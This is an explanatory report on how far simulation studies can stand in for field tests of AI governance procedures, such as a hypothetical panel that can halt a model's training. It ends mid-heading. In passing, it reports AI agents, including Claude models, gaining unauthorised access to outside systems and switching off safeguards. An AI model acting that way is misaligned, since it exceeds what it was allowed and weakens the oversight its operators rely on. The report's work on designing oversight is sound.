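# When a simulation study counts as credible evidence for a governance procedure that cannot yet be field-tested

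## Procedures that cannot yet be field-tested, and the simulations used instead

In the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a governance procedure is a set of rules on who decides what, using which information and by when. Some procedures are routine, such as a company's yearly report to a regulator. Others are for emergencies, such as a panel with the power to halt a model's training, or a hotline two governments can use to warn each other of an accident. The usual way to find out whether a procedure works is a field test, a trial with the real decision-makers, powers, incentives and consequences. For emergency procedures, that trial often cannot be run before the emergency in which the procedure has to work.

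A simulation study can supply some of the missing evidence. It is a planned set of runs in which people, software or language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) act out the procedure in constructed situations, with a report of the findings. Its intended use is the decision that the results should inform, and its credibility is the reader's grounds for trusting the results for that stated use. Credibility is tied to one use because a study that helps a drafting committee choose between two deadlines may be of very little help to a minister deciding whether to rely on the procedure in a crisis.

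### Why a field test may be unavailable

The event that triggers a procedure may be rare, depending on where the threshold is set. Unauthorised access by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, was fairly common in 2026. The developer Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. California's attorney general, whose state is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A procedure triggered by incidents like these would build up a track record within months. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that he expects governments to concern themselves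 with graver cases, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. People designing a procedure for such cases cannot wait for enough of them to occur to judge whether it works.

A trial can also be too dangerous. Testing whether a panel stops a training run in time would require a run that has actually gone wrong, with real systems exposed to it. On an alert line between rival governments, a test message realistic enough to test its recipients' judgement could start the crisis that the line exists to prevent. A message marked as a test is safe, but it shows little more than whether the line works.

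Some procedures cannot be field-tested because nobody yet holds the power they would use. A panel of volunteers can advise a company to stop, but until its orders have the force of law, nobody can observe whether the company would obey them, fight them in court or comply only in part.

Some procedures concern AI systems that do not exist. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in November 2026 of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, and found human control over it hard to imagine. Rules for overseeing such a system cannot be tested on it today, and a trial on present models would show only how the rules work on those models.

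Some of these obstacles last longer than others. A legislature can create a missing power in one session, but a live trial remains dangerous. The obstacles usually block only part of a procedure. Staff can test the contact list, the reporting form and the duty roster under real conditions at any time, so simulation only has to cover the rest.

### Two arrangements from September 2026

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and a dialogue that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments did not agree on a name for the subject. The American text refers to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com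 Staff, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The idea was about three years old. It had nearly been abandoned in 2024, when Chinese negotiators in Switzerland treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the talks to export controls (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*).

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but without a major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, The Straits Times). By then, no public report of the channel operating had emerged.

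Much of the procedure is also still unwritten. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for notifying each other, and probably dedicated technical staff. He thinks the trigger will likely be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, a far lower threshold than Chan's hospital example. The lower threshold might produce a steady stream of alerts and the higher one almost none, and people on both sides could act out each before the governments choose. Those exercises would need concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war, which Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, told VOA are still lacking.

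Outside auditing under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is further along. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it says each company should have internal controls on its most capable models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The signatories have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the text doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai heads a firm that sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules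 on who may do them, but readers can check these omissions against the text.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), which it counts towards its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi objects that the access falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that on 3 December the White House and the signatories set dates for all signatories to have an external auditor by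 31 December and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

A real record is therefore coming, at least for OpenAI. Desai holds that independence is really tested when an assessment finds something the developer doesn't want to hear. The designers of a simulation can script such a finding, which nobody can schedule in a real audit.

### The pause panel

The worked example from here on is an invented procedure called the pause panel. It applies when a model, in training or in use inside the company that built it, gains access to a system nobody authorised it to use, or switches off a safeguard. The company must report the incident within 24 hours of any employee recognising it. The report must describe what happened, which model did it, what the model can still access and what the company has done so far.

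The report goes to seven outsiders with no financial tie to the company: three machine-learning specialists, two people who have handled emergencies in other industries, a lawyer, and a representative of the public. They may question staff and ask for records, and the company may argue its side. Within 72 hours of receiving the report, they vote on whether to stop training the model. Training stops only if four members vote to stop it, and it stays stopped until four vote to lift the order.

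Up to 96 hours can therefore pass between recognition and decision, and the model keeps training meanwhile unless the company chooses to halt it. A member's absence has the same effect as a vote to continue. Under the rules, people could also dispute when an employee "recognised" the incident, and an order could reach the company but not the contractor whose computers run the training. All four obstacles to a field test apply to the panel, at least in its most serious cases.

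### What separates a simulation study from its neighbours

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what an AI system can do. It could usefully measure how accurately a language model summarises incident reports for the panel, but nobody would be making decisions under the panel's rules. A forecast is a judgement about what will happen, such as twenty experts putting the chance that the panel meets its deadline at 70%. Nobody acts out the procedure, so the estimate can be no better than what the experts already believe, although they may well have read a simulation study first.

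A simulation study is harder to distinguish from a drill, because both can use the same script. The organisers of a drill take the rules as settled and train staff to follow them. A simulation study tests the rules, so its results must be able to count against them. If the panel misses its 72-hour deadline in a drill, the trainer schedules another session, whereas researchers running a study would report that 72 hours may be too short.

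A pilot is a small field test. If one company gave the panel authority over one training run, the panel's vote would put real money and reputations at stake. OpenAI's first round of outside evaluators is a pilot in this sense, since the evaluators examine real models and the company faces the consequences of what they publish.

### Four kinds of simulation

In a tabletop exercise, human players sit together while a facilitator gives them messages in a planned order: the company's report, then a correction, then a call from a journalist. The players talk, question and vote. Because the exercise keeps human judgement and the actual wording of the rules, it is good at exposing a clause that two members read in opposite ways. However, the incident is invented, and the facilitator's team usually plays the company. The exercise also compresses the 72 hours into an afternoon, so the players don't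 experience the same fatigue, and they face no threat of a lawsuit.

An agent-based model replaces the people with software. Each simulated member or company follows simple numerical rules, and the program runs the procedure thousands of times with different random draws. The model keeps the real procedure's structure, such as its deadlines, voting rules and queues. A hand calculation can illustrate the approach. Suppose an incident is grave enough that each member would independently vote to stop with probability 0.8. If all seven members are present, the chance that at least four vote to stop is about 97%. If each member also has a one in five chance of being unreachable, the probability of a vote to stop falls to 0.64 per member, and the panel's chance of stopping the run drops to about 78%. Because the probabilities are invented, the calculation proves nothing about real people, but it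 does show how much the panel depends on attendance, a weakness that its designers could remove by appointing substitutes.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) tested a framework for governing AI agents in hospitals by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with fresh random draws. It compared the framework with no governance, a bare register of agents and a light version of a general risk framework, in three synthetic organisations over six monthly steps. The framework cut incidents by 56 to 63% compared with no governance. The simulation used assumed values for every event probability, detection rate and adoption curve, so that figure is a consequence of the assumptions more than a measurement of hospitals. The sensitivity analysis is more instructive because it shows that adoption is the assumption a hospital most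 needs to check. When adoption of the framework stalled, about 80% of the benefit vanished.

In a society of language-model agents, the designers give each copy of a model a role, such as panel chair, company lawyer or security engineer, and the copies exchange messages until they reach a decision or the deadline passes. Such a simulation includes argument, evasive reports and persuasion, which equations handle badly, and it can run hundreds of times overnight. But every participant is a model standing in for a person, and Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) warn in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that developers struggle to make simulated agents behave realistically rather than as stereotypes.

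A full rehearsal puts the real staff at their own desks, with their own phones, software and lawyers, for the whole 24 and 72 hours. Only the incident and its consequences are fictitious. Members have to sleep, hand over to colleagues and find the missing log file themselves. This is as near as a simulation comes to a field test, but no money is lost when training "stops", and the company's managers know it. A rehearsal also has to wait until somebody has appointed the panel. Because it occupies so many people for days, organisers can run only a few rehearsals, compared with thousands of software simulations. A sensible programme might use the less demanding methods to look for situations in which the panel fails, then use its one or two rehearsals to test those.

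### The four requirements and the disclaimer

Four requirements affect how much credibility a study of any of these kinds can claim. Its runs must cover the relevant scenarios, so the paper must define a set of possible situations, or combinations of conditions, and state what share of it the runs include (scenario coverage). Each run must have a full log, a time-ordered record of inputs, messages, decisions and interventions. People independent of the study must try to make the procedure, or the study's conclusion, fail (external adversarial review). The study must be published with any dissents, which are signed or attributable statements of disagreement by participants or reviewers. A study that meets all four requirements must still carry a readiness disclaimer, which states that its results do not show the procedure is fit for high-stakes use and explains why.

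The combination is a synthesis, and no adopted standard is known to include all four. Luo and colleagues propose measures similar to parts of it. They want every consequential choice in a policy simulation, including the choice of scenarios, attributed to a named party and entered in the official record. Whoever commissioned the work would not control validation, the check on how well a simulation represents the real world for its intended use. People affected by the resulting policy should have a formal way to contest the simulation, and developers should publish reports on how they built and validated it and how others have used it. These measures would not by themselves ensure that each run is logged, that the independent validator tries to break anything, or that objections are printed beside the result. Luo and colleagues write that they know of no widely adopted boundaries on when and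 how policymakers should use such simulations.

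## What a simulation can and cannot show

A study of the pause panel could support several conclusions, but some need far more evidence than others, and evidence for one may not support another. The most modest conclusion is that people can carry out the procedure at all. Researchers might also claim that it fails in a particular way, does better than an alternative, or will work in the field at a stated rate.

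### Four claims and their evidence

One complete run is enough to show that people can carry out a procedure, provided the players had no more time, information or help than real members would have. If seven suitable volunteers receive a report, question the company's staff and vote within 72 hours of real time, the work fits the deadline, at least for that incident and for members like them. A software run can establish that the rules never lead to a deadlock, but it can't show that a tired member could read 200 pages of training records in a night.

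One run can also reveal a failure, but researchers then have to find the cause and argue that it exists outside the simulation. Some failures can be found from the rules alone. The panel needs four votes to stop training, for example, so it cannot do so when four of its seven members are unreachable. Runs with people are more useful for failures that depend on behaviour, although the same behaviour can have several causes. Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, give the example of pregnant women who miss an automated health call, one because she shares a household phone and another because she distrusts the caller. A simulation could reproduce the missed calls exactly and still lead health officials to the wrong remedy. Similarly, a simulated company that reports its incident after 40 hours may have a slow approval chain, or it may have something to hide. A simpler form might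 fix the first problem, while the second probably calls for penalties. Kim and Boggust want researchers to state whether their claim concerns behaviour or the reasons behind it, and to supply evidence for that kind of claim.

To claim that one version of a procedure beats another, researchers need to test both in the same scenarios, with players of similar skill, and find a difference that persists when the simulation's design changes. The comparison can tolerate many faults, because a fault that harms both versions equally usually leaves their order unchanged. A fault that favours one version is more dangerous. Suppose researchers compare reporting deadlines of 24 and 72 hours, and the person playing the company always files a complete report. The shorter deadline will look better than it should, because the simulation leaves out the less complete reports it would probably produce in practice.

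Simulations built from language models are especially prone to this problem. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, warn that seemingly minor choices, such as the wording of an agent's persona or how its memory is cut short, can dominate the results and produce spurious differences. They add that many real interventions work by changing incentives, which a simulation consisting only of conversation may be unable to represent. For example, a fine for late reporting gives an agent little reason to report on time if it has no money to lose.

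The hardest claim to support is that the panel will stop a given share of dangerous training runs, say nine in ten. It requires either a representative sample of real uses or a simulation that has matched real outcomes often enough, and in similar enough conditions, to be trusted where no outcomes are available. An unused procedure has neither, and establishing a low failure rate would also take many trials. Running the simulation ten thousand times would give a precise figure for the simulated panel, but that figure could still be badly wrong for the real one.

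### Why nobody can verify a model of an open system

The difficulty with the last claim applies to models more generally. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, where "verify" means to demonstrate that the model is true. The paper discusses computer models of groundwater and rock, including those used to judge a proposed site for nuclear waste.

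They start from the premise that people can prove a prediction true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result. Mathematical proofs meet this condition, but models of natural systems do not, because modellers know their inputs only in part, lose detail when they average over large blocks of rock, and rely on further assumptions to interpret their measurements. A good match with observations does not prove a model correct, since different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel each other.

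Inferring that a model is true because its prediction was correct is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Suppose the simulated pause panel will meet its deadline if its rules are sound, and it does meet the deadline. This does not prove that the rules are sound, because the panel may have met the deadline because the incident was easy.

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model only partly and by degrees. A model's past success is also a weak guarantee of future success. They cite a review of five follow-up studies that compared earlier models with what later happened and found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

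The pause panel also belongs to an open system, which includes courts, journalists, contractors and rival companies. The four-vote rule is a small closed system inside it, so anyone can prove that three members cannot stop a training run. Whether a company would obey four members depends on the larger system, so nobody can prove that it would.

Many modellers use "verification" in a more modest sense, to mean checking that a simulation's builders followed its design, as this report does from here on. Oreskes and colleagues regard such checks as a critical step in developing software, but would rather call the usual kind "benchmarking", because "verified" suggests a proof that nobody has. The term "validation" has been just as contentious. Rykiel (1996) found ecologists' statements about it confusing and often mutually exclusive. Some thought that modellers could validate a model, others that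 they could only invalidate one.

The argument against verification may be too broad to show that simulations are weaker evidence than field tests. Oreskes and colleagues accept that it applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it counts against field tests as well. The panel's success at one company would not prove that it will succeed at another. Ranking field tests above simulations, as most people would, therefore requires a further reason.

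### What a field test adds

A popular reason for preferring experiments to simulations is that an experiment works on a piece of the world, made of the same material as its target, while a simulation works only on a model. Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, agrees that experiments have an advantage but rejects this explanation. Things made of the same material can behave quite differently, as rubber tyres and rubber balls do. Close resemblance is not enough either. Green nephrite looks more like green jadeite than lavender jadeite does, but lavender jadeite is the better guide to green jadeite's density.

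Her own explanation develops the philosopher Francesco Guala's idea of blackboxing, which is that an experimenter can rely on an unknown part of the world without describing it. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles, which are helium atoms stripped of their electrons, at thin gold foil to see how they scattered. The scattering depended on how positive charge was distributed inside the gold atoms, but Geiger and Marsden could observe it even though nobody yet knew that distribution. Someone simulating the experiment with the same knowledge would have had to guess the distribution, and the result would have depended partly on that guess.

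Roush derives a limited thesis from this case. When an experimenter and a simulator with equal skill and the same background knowledge address a definite question about the actual world, the experiment is superior if two conditions hold. First, an unknown feature must help determine the answer, and the experimenter must be able to interpret the result without knowing that feature. Second, the sample must be of the same kind as the target, in a sense strong enough to justify expecting the unknown feature to be alike in both. The experiment loses this advantage when scientists already know everything that determines the answer.

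Both conditions matter for the pause panel. Nobody knows how a company's managers would behave if an order to stop threatened them with large losses. A field test has the advantage of showing how they actually behave, whereas in a tabletop exercise the facilitator has to decide what they do. But AI companies differ from one another in ways that atoms of gold do not, and a trial at a small company that volunteered would be poor evidence about a large one defending its most valuable model.

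Roush's argument also helps to sort simulations, although she does not use it that way. A full rehearsal is partly an experiment, because real staff get tired and misread clauses without the designers having to write that in. The designers only have to invent the incident and its consequences. In a society of language-model agents, nobody scripts what each agent will argue either, but the agents are not the same kind of thing as panel members, so their arguments are not a sample of what members would argue. Li and Tao make the related point that an agent can produce a convincing transcript by the wrong decision process.

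Wendy Parker and Eric Winsberg, whose work Roush discusses, deny that experiments have any such advantage in principle. They hold that both methods depend on a relevant similarity between the thing studied and the target, and that researchers have to argue for that similarity each time. They also point out that some simulations are better guides than the experiments scientists can do on the same question, even when the experiments use the same material as the target, as with small physical models of the weather. Roush answers that a simulation should be compared with the experiment that would settle the question if anyone could run it, rather than with the experiments available now.

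Her answer is sound as philosophy, but it doesn't change the options of the panel's designers, who cannot hold the field test they would want. Beisbart, another philosopher in this debate, proposes that computer simulations are not experiments but can model possible ones. A run of the pause panel fits that description well because it models a field test, and its designers had to supply whatever the test would have revealed.

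### Judging a simulation by its purpose

Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that evaluators should test whether a model is adequate for a given purpose, rather than whether it is true. Modellers usually know from the outset that their model is false, because they have deliberately simplified it, so it makes little sense to confirm it as if it might be true. Calling a model "confirmed" can also lead people to trust results that the test did not cover.

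She distinguishes two senses of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it then achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if it is very likely to achieve the purpose whenever people use it in that way. A simulation might lead one committee to the right deadline by luck, and so be adequate only in the first sense. In both senses, adequacy depends on the users, their method and their circumstances as well as on how the model represents its target, so an accurate model of the panel is inadequate for a committee that cannot understand its output.

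To test a model's adequacy directly, scientists check how it performs in a sample of the uses in question. Parker gives the example of a model that predicts how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Nobody would want to wait for the material to spread before testing the model, but scientists can test it indirectly by comparing its predictions with the known spread of other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, success there only weakly supports using the model for the reactor.

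Haasnoot and colleagues faced a similar problem with a model for ranking water policies in the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. According to Parker, they compared parts of the model with records of past lake levels, and checked whether experts and stakeholders found its response to altered dikes plausible. The panel's designers could similarly time how long it takes to reach seven people at a weekend, or how long engineers need to write an incident report, and compare those times with the simulated ones. Parker also notes that Haasnoot and colleagues did not explain why their checks, taken together, were sufficient, a weakness the panel's designers would share.

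A critic might object that this approach is too demanding, because evaluators often can't tell whether a model is adequate. Parker's answer is to look for an easier purpose that is still of interest, such as showing that something could happen instead of predicting that it will.

Another difficulty arises when the producers and users of a result are strangers. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues from a case in microbiome research that this separation can stop adequacy for purpose from being a good standard. Wallis discusses models of data, not simulations, but simulation studies may well have the same problem, as when a minister reads a study written for a drafting committee. Stating the intended use makes the mismatch visible, though the minister can still rely on the study for something else.

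### Exploring the consequences of assumptions

Parker's easier purpose is close to what modellers call exploratory modelling, in which researchers vary the assumptions they are unsure of and record what follows from each. The result is a conditional statement, which can be useful even if nobody knows whether its condition holds. A predictive model instead combines the best available estimates to forecast what will happen, and its user needs the whole combination to be close enough to the truth. Roush excludes exploratory use from her thesis about the superiority of experiment. Oreskes and colleagues doubt models' predictions but recommend models for "what if" questions, because the answers show where more data would help most.

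The attendance calculation for the pause panel becomes exploratory when researchers vary the absence rate. The panel has a 97% chance of stopping the run with full attendance, 90% if each member is unreachable one time in ten, and 57% if each is unreachable one time in three. A committee that wants at least a 90% chance can therefore tolerate an absence rate of about one in ten, and it should find out how often people like the panel's members really can't be reached.

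Suppose instead that all seven members rely on the same company report and therefore always vote the same way. Even with full attendance, the chance of a vote to stop then falls from 97% to 80%, the same as for a single member. A designer who varied only attendance would miss this and might spend the whole budget on substitutes who would read the same report.

One risk of exploration is that somebody will later quote the 90% without its conditions. Researchers may also be biased in choosing which assumptions to vary. Oreskes and colleagues caution that a model may confirm its users' biases, and they think models are most useful for challenging accepted ideas.

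### Why a fail usually teaches more than a pass

Suppose that half of all procedures like the pause panel are sound, meaning that they would work in the field. A sound procedure passes a certain simulation 95% of the time, and an unsound one passes 60% of the time because the simulation omits whatever would make it fail. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

If a simulation tests 100 sound procedures and 100 unsound ones, and 95 of the sound ones and 60 of the unsound ones pass, then 95 of the 155 that pass are sound. A pass therefore raises the probability that a procedure is sound from 50% to only 61%. Five sound procedures and 40 unsound ones fail, so a fail raises the probability that a procedure is unsound from 50% to 89%.

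Better scenarios and outside review could lower the false-pass rate, the share of unsound procedures that pass the simulation. If the rate fell from 60% to 20%, a procedure that passed would have an 83% probability of being sound. Repeating the original simulation would not have the same effect. For example, if every run leaves out the contractor whose computers do the training, ten passes are hardly better than one as evidence that the order to stop will reach those computers.

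A procedure's failure in a simulation carries more weight than its success, but not as a matter of logic, because the fault may lie in the simulation. Oreskes and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry when comparing a model with the world, where a model that fails to reproduce observations must be faulty somewhere, while one that succeeds may still be wrong.

If a simulation is harsher than reality, a pass is stronger evidence than a fail. Suppose the organisers compress 72 hours into three, lose half the records and have two members fall ill. Perhaps only 30% of sound procedures would pass, and 5% of unsound ones. A pass would then be strong evidence that a procedure is sound, because sound procedures pass six times as often as unsound ones. A fail would be only weak evidence that it is unsound, because most sound procedures fail too.

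| Simulation | Sound procedures that pass | Unsound procedures that pass | Probability sound after a pass | Probability unsound after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits what would break the procedure | 95% | 60% | 61% | 89% |
| Better scenarios and review | 95% | 20% | 83% | 94% |
| Harsher than reality | 30% | 5% | 86% | 58% |

In general, if sound procedures pass more often than unsound ones, a fail is stronger evidence than a pass exactly when unsound procedures pass more often than sound ones fail. In the original simulation, unsound procedures pass 60% of the time and sound ones fail 5% of the time, so a fail is stronger evidence. In the harsh simulation, unsound procedures pass 5% of the time and sound ones fail 70% of the time, so a pass is stronger evidence.

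Most simulations of emergency procedures are probably milder than a real emergency, because designers can include only the problems they have thought of and players know that nobody will sue them. But the same exercise can also be too harsh in other ways. A tabletop session, for example, carries no risk of lawsuits but gives players little time. If a panel misses its deadline in such a session, the organisers should rerun it with more time before they blame the rules. If members misread a clause even with plenty of time and the text in front of them, the drafters can start rewriting it.

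## How existing standards grade a simulation's credibility

For a real simulation, nobody would know the pass rates used in those calculations. Engineers who rely on simulations have the same problem, so they grade the work behind a result: the sources of its data, the checks its builders ran, and how closely the simulated conditions match those of the decision. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) contains a detailed scheme of this kind. NASA developed the standard in response to a 2004 report that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and the current revision has 43 requirements. NASA wrote it mainly for spacecraft and their ground systems, but encourages people to apply it to other subjects.

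### Checking against the design and against the world

Verification checks the program against its design. It should catch, for example, a program that stops training at three votes when the design requires four. NASA divides verification into code verification and solution verification. Code verification establishes that the program contains everything in the design and nothing more. Solution verification checks for numerical errors and has to be repeated each time somebody uses the simulation.

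Validation, the check against the real world, starts before anyone writes a program. In conceptual validation, reviewers ask whether the design includes the things that matter. A design for the pause panel that omits the contractor whose computers run the training should fail at this point. Empirical validation comes later and compares the simulation's results with a referent, which can be data, knowledge or a comparable real system. The best referent is the real system. NASA also accepts a similar system or a more detailed simulation, but then reviewers also have to judge how close that referent is to the real system.

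The domain of validation is the range of inputs over which simulated results have agreed with the referent. If a simulation predicts how long it takes to assemble the seven panel members, and its predictions have been shown to match real call-outs only on weekdays, a weekend incident lies outside the domain. The program will still produce a figure for the weekend, but nobody has shown that it is reliable.

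Builders often adjust a simulation's parameters until its results match the referent. NASA calls this calibration. A match with the same data is then weak evidence, because the builders adjusted the simulation to produce it. *[In]Credible Models* (2024), a paper on agent-based models in policy-making, describes a remedy proposed by the researcher Duong, in which builders tune the simulation on one part of the data and test it on the rest. A procedure that has never been used may have too little data to divide.

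### Decisions to make before the first run

NASA requires a record of a simulation's intended use. The record covers the parts of the real system the simulation represents, the expected results, the intended domain of validation and the decision the results will inform. For the pause panel, the record might specify that the simulation represents the 96 hours between recognition and vote, and that a drafting committee will use it to choose between reporting deadlines of 24 and 72 hours.

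The team next rates how critical that use is, using two five-step scales. The first rates the consequences of a wrong decision, from negligible to catastrophic. The second rates the simulation's influence on the decision, which depends on how much else the decision-makers know. Influence ranges from negligible, when they have ample data from the real system operating in its real environment, to "controlling", when they have no data from the real system or a similar one and no other model.

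The two ratings place the simulation in one of 25 boxes on NASA's example grid. If the box is red, the team is a clear candidate for following the whole standard. If it is yellow, managers decide with a technical official whether to follow it, and if it is green, there is no pressing need to. A simulation with controlling influence falls in a red box if the possible harm is moderate or worse. If the possible harm is catastrophic, the box is never green, even when the simulation's influence is negligible.

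No pause panel has ever sat, so the influence of a simulation of one is controlling unless there are comparable records or a second model. If the drafting committee can revise the deadline next year, a mistake may have only minor consequences, and the study falls in a yellow box. If a minister relies on the same runs to decide that the panel can stop a dangerous model, the study falls in a red box. Ample records from similar bodies would lower the influence by one step and a credible second model by another, but neither would move the minister's use out of the red.

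Under the principle of risk-based credibility, the evidence required rises with the simulation's influence and with the harm a wrong decision could do. According to *[In]Credible Models*, the US Coast Guard similarly matches the effort spent on checking a simulation to the importance and risk of its use. The rank of the people who approve the simulation also depends on the stakes.

The third thing to settle is the acceptance criteria, which state what will count as good enough in verification, validation, uncertainty and sensitivity, and set a threshold for each of the grades described below. At NASA the project team proposes them early, and a technical official approves them. The panel's designers might require, for example, that nine in ten simulated assembly times fall within two hours of the measured ones. If they chose that margin after seeing the results, they could always find one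 the simulation met.

When development ends, the builders record the simulation's permissible uses, which follow from its assumptions and its domains of verification and validation. Anyone who wants to use the simulation states a proposed use, and somebody compares it with the permissible ones. Suppose the committee's simulation assumes that a company obeys every order. Using it to tell the minister whether companies would obey is not a permissible use, because the simulation doesn't include disobedience. Users who go ahead anyway have to attach a warning to their results.

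### Eleven grades and no pass mark

NASA's standard has five factors to grade when a simulation is finished and six more after it has been used. Earlier versions had a single assessment, but the 2024 revision split it because some teams only build simulations and others only run them. Each factor receives a level from 0 to 4, where 0 means insufficient evidence. A team must satisfy every condition of a level to claim it.

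| Factor | What level 1 requires | What level 4 requires |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability (development)** | | |
| Data pedigree | Informal documents for some data; known sources for all significant data | All data traceable to the real system, with acceptable accuracy, precision and uncertainty |
| Verification | Informal checks with some documentation | Reliable checks of the whole model; every error within requirements |
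| Validation | A conceptual model that fits a clearly stated problem | Agreement with the real system in its operating environment, over its full range |
| Technical review | A favourable informal review by colleagues | A favourable independent review, with the evidence reproduced by the reviewers |
| Process management | Informal records of roles, requirements and versions | A controlled process that the team measures and improves |
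| **Results (use)** | | |
| Use assessment | Suitable purpose and assumptions, even if this is the first use | A use inside the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier ones |
| Input pedigree | As for data pedigree, but for the inputs to the runs | As for data pedigree |
| Uncertainty | Sources of uncertainty described in words | Statistical analysis of every output, covering all known sources |
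| Robustness | Sensitivity inferred from similar problems | Sensitivity measured for most parameters and many combinations |
| Technical review | As above, for the use | As above |
| Process management | As above, for the use | As above |

The levels in between are the most informative for validation. At level 2, the simulation agrees with measurements from a representative system on at least some of the important results. Level 3 requires agreement with the real system, in a representative environment, on all the important results. Builders may instead compare their simulation with a more detailed one, but only if that one has itself reached the level they are claiming, so any chain of comparisons must end in measurements of the real system or a representative one.

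NASA requires teams to report every level and how far each falls short of its threshold, but it sets no minimum. A team whose simulation scored 0 on every factor could comply by reporting the zeros. This is reasonable at NASA, which uses simulations for everything from rough sketches to launch decisions, because the technical official can refuse a threshold that is too low for the use. Researchers who study a governance procedure usually answer to no such official. They could set every threshold at 1 and report that they had met them all, so readers should check the levels as well as whether the thresholds were met.

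### What can serve as a referent when no field data exist

A software simulation of the pause panel cannot score above level 2 for validation until the panel exists, because levels 3 and 4 require measurements of the real system. A full rehearsal with the appointed members and the company's own staff could arguably count as the real system in a representative environment, and it would show how long it takes to write the report and reach a vote. But level 3 covers all the important results, including whether managers obey an order that costs real money, which a rehearsal cannot show.

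Designers can still find partial referents, which resemble part of the procedure or part of its circumstances. One source is comparable institutions, such as the outside committee that monitors a drug trial and can advise the sponsor to stop it. Designers can judge how far such a comparison holds with a checklist that *[In]Credible Models* adopts from research on experiments. It covers the units (the people or organisations), the treatment (what someone does to them), the outcome and the setting. The committee and the panel have similar units, since both consist of outside experts, and partly similar outcomes. Their treatments differ because a committee's advice is weaker than a panel's order, and their settings differ because a drug-trial committee mostly meets on planned dates to review data prepared for it. The committee's records might therefore help to validate the simulated discussion,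 but they would provide little evidence about assembling seven people overnight.

Records of real AI incidents can also be used to check the simulated reporting time, if they give both the date a company learned of an incident and the date it told the authorities. Even one case can expose a bad simulation. If no simulated company ever takes longer than three days to report and a real one took four weeks, the builders have left something out. But one case can't establish what is typical, and a collection of cases would probably be biased because it would omit incidents that companies never reported. The dates may also be imprecise, since a company may date its knowledge from the day its lawyers confirmed the incident, whereas the pause panel's clock starts when any employee recognises it.

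Designers can use the same records in a test that Schruben proposed and *[In]Credible Models* describes. Experts receive a shuffled pile of real and simulated reports and try to tell them apart. For the panel, the pile would mix real companies' incident reports with reports written by players. If the experts pick out the players' reports because they are too candid, the designers know what to change. If they can't, the reports look right, although the decisions behind them may still be unrealistic.

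Component tests, such as the weekend call-outs already mentioned, each measure one part of a procedure. The measurements are real, but adding them up can mislead. Engineers may need ten hours to write a report on a quiet day and much longer when they are also trying to shut the model out of somebody else's network. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a study of controlled test environments for AI systems, lists a similar problem first among its technical gaps. Researchers can show that a simulation represents one channel well, such as a robot's vision or its timing, but evidence for separate channels does not combine into evidence for the whole. The ranking is the authors' judgement and has no statistical basis, but the problem is easy to recognise in a procedure whose steps compete for the same staff.

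### A healthcare simulation without healthcare data

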